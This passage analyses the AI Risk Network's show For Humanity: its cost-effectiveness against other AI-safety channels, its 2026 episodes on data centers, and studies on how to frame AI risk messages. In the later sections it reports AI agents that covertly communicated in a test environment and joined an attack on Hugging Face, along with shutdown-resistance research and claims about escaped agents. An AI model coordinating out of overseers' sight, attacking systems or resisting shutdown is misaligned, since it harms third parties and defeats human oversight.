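How the network compares under this method depends heavily on how much of each episode viewers watch. At $50,000 a month, the network would need 7.5 to 15 million quality-adjusted minutes a month to match the good channels. With all three weights set at 1, that would take about 1 to 2 million views a month if viewers watch 12% of an hour-long episode (7.2 minutes per view), or about 380,000 to 760,000 if they watch 33%. At Dickens's 8 views per dollar, $50,000 brings in 400,000 views, which is just above the minimum needed if viewers watch 33% and far below it if they watch 12%.

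Setting the weights at 1 is not unfair to the network, because Abramovitch's own weights roughly cancel out. He gave every channel at least 2 for its audience, but all but Miles's less than 0.5 for getting the message across.

Promoted views cause a further problem. Abramovitch replied to critics that advertising already counts as a cost, so a channel that buys views gains no unfair advantage. That is correct as accounting, but Trazzi pointed out that if a channel pays for nearly all its views, the formula mostly measures the price of YouTube advertisements. Chen agreed that paid viewers are less engaged by default, though he thought advertisements might work well for reaching people who had never heard of the subject. Sherman wants to reach those people, so the network might deserve a smaller discount than a channel trying to recruit researchers.

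The most serious objection to counting minutes watched is that watch time is not the ultimate goal. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed counting the actions that follow a view. His example is a video by Siliconversations, a small channel, that was entirely about emailing elected representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one per 40 views. A much more polished video by Rational Animations, made with the advocacy group ControlAI, had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails.

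Actions are an incomplete measure too, because a career change can take years. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works mostly through newspapers, suggested measuring beliefs. In the group's surveys, an average of 22% of people exposed to its work changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and the change lasted. A similar survey of *For Humanity* viewers would measure the show's effect better than its view count does.

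The data were also rough. Miles calculated that the first version had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15 because it overestimated his funding and left out his videos for the channel Computerphile. The network's sixth place is therefore best read as a rough middle ranking.

### Other ways to reach people

The channels in the ranking have quite different aims. Abramovitch and Chen reported or estimated the costs below, except for the network's. The last column is Dickens's recalculation from September 2025.

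| Channel | Format | Main audience | Cost | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Network | Long interviews and weekly news discussion | People outside the field | About $50,000 a month | 8 |
| Robert Miles | Explanations to camera | Technically minded viewers | About $1 million over ten years, which Miles disputes | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | General viewers | $4.4 million in total | 5 |
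| AI in Context | Highly produced storytelling | Not yet narrowly defined | $126,000 for its first major video | 36 |
| Doom Debates | Debates and interviews | People who want to hear the arguments tested | Includes Shapira's unpaid time | 1 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Technical interviews | People who follow or work in AI | $750,000 over two years, with $500,000 in revenue | 23 |

Views per dollar can be a poor measure of influence. Miles ranks just below the network on that measure, yet he was the first AI-safety YouTuber that everyone Abramovitch asked could name, and three people said they worked in the field because of him. His viewers are the kind of people who might become researchers. Sherman wants to reach parents and voters, who are worth reaching for a different reason, and it is harder to detect that a parent has become worried than that someone has become a researcher.

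Doom Debates is the closest to *For Humanity* in subject and shares a host with *Warning Shots*. The title of its Manifund page describes it as "Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk". Doom Debates came last in the ranking, but Shapira objected that the method is unfair to young channels, which spend heavily before they build an audience. The network could make the same argument, although *For Humanity* was nearly two years old by then.

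Sherman's network compares less favorably with AI in Context, a channel from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The channel spent two and a half times the network's monthly budget on one video and got more than four times as many views per dollar. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, warned that this was a single success and that later videos would probably do less well. Still, the result suggests that one carefully made story can do better with a general audience than many long conversations.

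Other groups have stopped trying to build an audience from nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI-safety organizations, including ControlAI, were approaching established creators. Among them were the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, over a hundred times the number reported for Sherman. Those subscribers came for physics and engineering, so they are much less likely than Sherman's to have already heard the argument about AI extinction risk. The disadvantage is that Veritasium will not cover the subject every week, as Sherman can.

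## The 2026 turn to data centers and the dispute over leading with extinction

In October 2026, *For Humanity*'s description still read "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI". But between May and early September, Sherman devoted at least four episodes to data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Much of what his guests discussed would matter just as much without any concern about superintelligence.

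### Electricity bills, water and battery fires

Elena Schlossberg, who appeared on May 2, has fought data centers in Northern Virginia for twelve years. In 2014 Amazon proposed a campus in Prince William County that needed a new transmission line. She explains in The AI Risk Network's notes that a utility can treat such a line as public infrastructure, take private land to build it and charge all its customers for it. Her coalition showed that 97% of the line's power would go to Amazon. It fought for four years to make the company pay, losing the first round but eventually winning. Schlossberg thinks companies would build far less if they covered their own costs, because people spend more when someone else is paying.

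Jon Billow, the electrical contractor who had emailed Sherman, was the next guest, on May 30. He said about five manufacturers supply the critical power equipment for data centers, and all of them have long backlogs. He expected projects to finish years later than AI companies promise, which would give governments time to prepare. His episode is the most directly relevant of the four to the question of when dangerous AI might arrive.

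The two later episodes were mostly about fire and water. On August 29 Sherman interviewed a campaigner from Round Rock, Texas, whom The AI Risk Network identifies only as Gary. He has spent more than fifty years in public safety, and he used open-records requests to get the report on a fire at a data center near his home. It took 44 firefighters almost five hours to control. (The notes date the fire to March 2024 but also place it a few months after Gary founded his group in December 2025, so one date must be wrong.)

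That fire involved lead-acid batteries. Newer data centers mostly use lithium-ion batteries, in which one overheating cell heats its neighbors and a fire can restart hours after the flames go out. Gary estimates such a fire could need one to two million gallons of water. A rural tanker truck carries 2,000 to 3,000 gallons, so even one million would take more than 300 trips.

David Senter, a Texas farmer who leads the American Agriculture Movement, appeared on September 3. He said a rural fire chief had told him that the fire crew would "just have to sit and watch it burn". Senter also described wells running dry near data centers in West Texas, where farmers depend on an aquifer that refills very slowly. The episode notes cite a University of Texas estimate that data centers could use 3 to 9% of the state's water by 2040, depending on growth and cooling technology.

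### Making unsafe AI bad for business

Sherman is interested in these fights because he thinks making unsafe AI unprofitable could slow AI down. In January 2026 he interviewed Peter Sparber, who had helped design the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. Sparber said AI companies were using the same methods, and that powerful industries nearly always outlast lawmakers. He wanted campaigners to make unsafe AI bad for business through liability, investor pressure, third-party standards and local resistance. By March, according to The AI Risk Network, Sherman was arguing that laws and treaties alone would not be enough, and was calling a world where unsafe AI is unprofitable "the winning state".

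Data centers suit this strategy because a town can block one without waiting for Congress. Sherman told Jeffrey Ladish that the main lesson of these revolts was that people have agency. When residents of a town in Indiana or New Jersey stop one of the world's largest companies, people find it harder to believe they are powerless. The fights also unite voters who agree on little else. Gary thought data center opponents might be the most persuadable audience for the argument about extinction, and Schlossberg said people's eyes open once they hear the full story.

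The strategy depends on law more than Sparber's argument suggests. Schlossberg wanted a rule about who pays for transmission lines, Gary and Senter want builders to follow stricter fire codes, and companies fear liability only if courts impose it. Sherman's claim that laws *alone* will not suffice is easier to defend than the claim in the title of Sparber's episode that laws, treaties and regulations "Won't Save Us".

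A bigger difficulty is that a company could satisfy every local complaint and still build a superintelligence. It could pay for its own power line, recycle its water and put its batteries in a separate fireproof building. Local fights reduce extinction risk only if they make computing scarce enough to slow the leading companies, or if the people who join them go on to demand more. Roman Yampolskiy, who returned to the show in September, objects to data centers only if they are used to build a "replacement for humanity".

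### Extinction first or present harms first

Guests had been challenging Sherman's emphasis on extinction for months. In December 2025 the journalist Jacob Ward told him that talking only about extinction alienates the public and weakens AI-safety efforts. Ward worries more that people will gradually stop making their own decisions because AI makes that convenient. In January Maxime Fournes, the new head of PauseAI Global, described job loss, harm to young people and data centers as ways to lead people to the larger danger.

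In March 2026 Sherman went to Brussels for PauseCon, a gathering of PauseAI volunteers, and debated Max Winga of the advocacy group ControlAI over whether to talk about extinction directly or start with harms that people already experience. Sherman probably argued for present harms and Winga for extinction. The episode notes don't identify who took which side, but they list data centers and "financial pain" among the strategies discussed, and Sherman soon devoted whole episodes to them. He did not give up the extinction argument, which he put to Schlossberg two months later.

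Two weeks after the Brussels episode, Sherman interviewed Philip Trippenbach, strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, a group of advertising and public relations professionals who work on AI risk. Trippenbach suggested that "this isn't fair" may persuade more people than "we're all going to die". The two messages are compatible, because Sherman's complaint in 2023 that young technologists had no authorization to gamble with other people's children was also about fairness. The same complaint applies to a family that pays for Amazon's power line.

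The campaign groups differ mainly in how they hope to turn public worry into policy. Seismic tailors its messages to different segments of the public, hoping that anger about chatbots or jobs will lead to testing and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. PauseAI wants a mass movement, and Fournes defends protests even when they are small. ControlAI tries to reach audiences that other people have built. It worked with Rational Animations and has approached the hosts of Veritasium.

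Daniel Roher, a documentary filmmaker, is less committed to one conclusion. He calls his film *The Apocaloptimist* "a first date with AI" for people who have not followed the subject. He interviewed Yudkowsky and the technology optimist Peter Diamandis, found both convincing and concluded that they could not both be right. His answer, reflected in the film's title, is to keep both the promise and the danger in view and to reject fatalism. This is easier for a newcomer to accept than Sherman's message, but it leaves the viewer to judge how large the danger is.

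### What the experiments found

People can find AI frightening but still rank it below the cost of living and do nothing about it. Concern, priority and action therefore have to be measured separately, and most studies measure concern.

The largest test addresses a common criticism of shows like Sherman's, that talk of doomsday distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk, which also includes catastrophes short of extinction. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

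The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. P is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Studies 1 and 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale (Study 1, P = 0.00) | +0.25 on 1–5 (P = 0.01); +0.31 on 1–10 (P = 0.25) |
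| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on 1–5 (Study 1, P = 0.00) | +0.12 on 1–5 (P = 0.22); +0.14 on 1–10 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | +0.36 on 1–10 (Study 2, P = 0.37) | +0.07 on 1–10 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | −0.42 on 1–10 (Study 2, P = 0.051) | +0.11 on 1–10 (P = 0.45 before adjustment, 0.67 after) |

The headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

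Sherman can therefore mention extinction without much fear that listeners will stop caring about their jobs, but the result does not show that he should mention it first. The result concerns individuals who read a few headlines, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, points out that such a result does not settle whether doomsday narratives affect funding, regulators and political agendas.

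Seismic's own research supports leading with issues other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

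This is the most direct comparison of the messages Sherman and Winga were debating, but it is limited evidence of what makes people act, because participants predicted what would move them and nobody checked whether they later did anything. The method also measures only how strong the messages are relative to one another, so a message in last place might still persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health. In Seismic's focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

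Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, though they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. A March 2026 event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that some audiences respond to blunt warnings of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it.

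The attendees had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the rise is weak evidence about the general public. Their situation does resemble that of someone who chooses to watch a long episode of *For Humanity*. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already so high that it rose only from 93% to 96%.

Getting people to prioritize AI is a much bigger problem outside such rooms. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when Seismic surveyed roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Sherman often puts public support at about 80%, and in Brussels he asked why so few of those people turn up.

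Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest a way to combine the two messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, which counts against Sherman's habit of opening with the AI builders' own admissions.

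The second script replaced the executives with a real incident. That summer, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test environment had found an unsanctioned way to communicate, and around 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the best order was present harms, the Hugging Face attack, future catastrophe, and then regulation.

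The finding is plausible but preliminary. Engagious gives no sample size, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction. In the first round, people also supported specific safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. If that holds more widely, Sherman may not need to convince everyone of the extinction risk to win policies that reduce it.

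There is less evidence about what people do. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether participants signed a petition, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Data centers have prompted people to act. According to the notes to Senter's episode, more than 500 residents protested against one near San Angelo, Texas, in April 2026, though this doesn't show that they would protest against superintelligence.

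### The argument from curiosity

When Sherman does raise extinction with newcomers, he now often adds an argument of his own, which he put to Roher in April and to Schlossberg in May. He says that curiosity is at the core of intelligence and that companies are building something designed to learn and explore. A system a million times smarter than people, he argues, would be too curious to stay within limits that people set.

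Roher replied that something so intelligent might equally become a benevolent guide. Schlossberg, a former school counselor, doubted that current systems are self-aware, so she did not consider them intelligent in her sense of the word. She found it more plausible that people would rely on AI for something like nuclear command and that it would make a fast, irreversible mistake. She compared this to *WarGames*, a film about a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than to *The Terminator*.

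A system that is good at learning won't necessarily want to explore more than anything else. It can learn quickly because its developers trained it to, without having any drive to escape. Even a curious system might find plenty to investigate within its limits. Roher's reply exposes this gap in the argument but doesn't show that the system would be safe, since great intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness either.

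Sherman could use the better argument in Yudkowsky's essay, that a system with slightly wrong goals has a reason to resist correction. Ladish's shutdown experiment fits that argument well, and its result doesn't require the AI to be curious or self-aware. Schlossberg's scenario doesn't require that either, but it calls for a narrower remedy, keeping AI out of decisions where one error could kill millions.

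### Coxon's resignation and the September surge

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) says the resignation set off a media frenzy and quotes Coxon's warning that "there is a strong chance we could all die in the immediate future". On September 15, NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. The public radio program On the Media then devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the subject.

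A couple of days after the resignation, Sherman interviewed Jim VandeHei, co-founder of Axios. VandeHei said lawmakers had been more active in 24 hours than at any time since AI arrived, though he doubted they would pass new laws that year. He wanted an independent body with the expertise to review new models before release and the power to shut down a dangerous one.

Sherman's P(doom) had fallen to about 70% that week, from 75–80% in April and a reported high of 85%. A warning of imminent death had made him more hopeful, which makes sense if his estimate depends on whether governments will act, since the resignation had finally got their attention. VandeHei put his own figure below 50%, citing his optimistic temperament and people's record of adapting under pressure. Both were estimating the chance that AI would kill them personally, which is narrower than what many P(doom) estimates cover,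 and neither offered a calculation.

The notes to these episodes are more careful than those of 2023. Since the Senter episode, they have listed sources and marked claims that the AI Risk Network could not confirm. The best example is the notes to Yampolskiy's episode of September 25, the latest listed in early October. They discuss the politician Andrew Yang's claim that escaped AI agents had planted self-replicating code "all over the internet". The network reports that later coverage did not support this, and that a fact-check found only smaller traces, such as an access token left on a public page. Some of the sourcing is still secondhand, as with the University of Texas water study, for which the notes cite a local news site.

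Yampolskiy proposed a simpler message in the episode. He would promote "tools", meaning narrow systems that people can check, and ban general superintelligent "agents". Sherman objected that tools can become more general as they improve. Yampolskiy agreed, but thought people would notice if a self-driving car started talking about philosophy and could go back to an earlier version.

The surge complicates Trippenbach and colleagues' case against leading with extinction, because a blunt extinction warning did reach Congress. But their claim was about sustained mobilization, and a few weeks of headlines do not refute it. Coxon also spoke after the Hugging Face attack, which was the kind of concrete example of the danger that Engagious found so persuasive.

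Polls from before the resignation showed widespread unease. In an August Heatmap News and Embold Research poll of more than 2,000 registered voters, 75% did not want a data center near their home, up from about 43% a year earlier. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in the VandeHei notes, 81% of Gen Z respondents expected AI to reduce their job opportunities. Neither result is about extinction, and both are consistent with Seismic's view that people worry most about what is close to home.

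This evidence does not show that *For Humanity* contributed to the surge. Sherman had been giving much the same warning for almost three years, to an audience of uncertain size, without a comparable reaction. The difference in September was that a researcher resigning from a leading company gave the warning, and the show's interview with VandeHei came after that news. Establishing even a small contribution would require finding out whether the lawmakers, journalists or voters who reacted had been watching Sherman beforehand.
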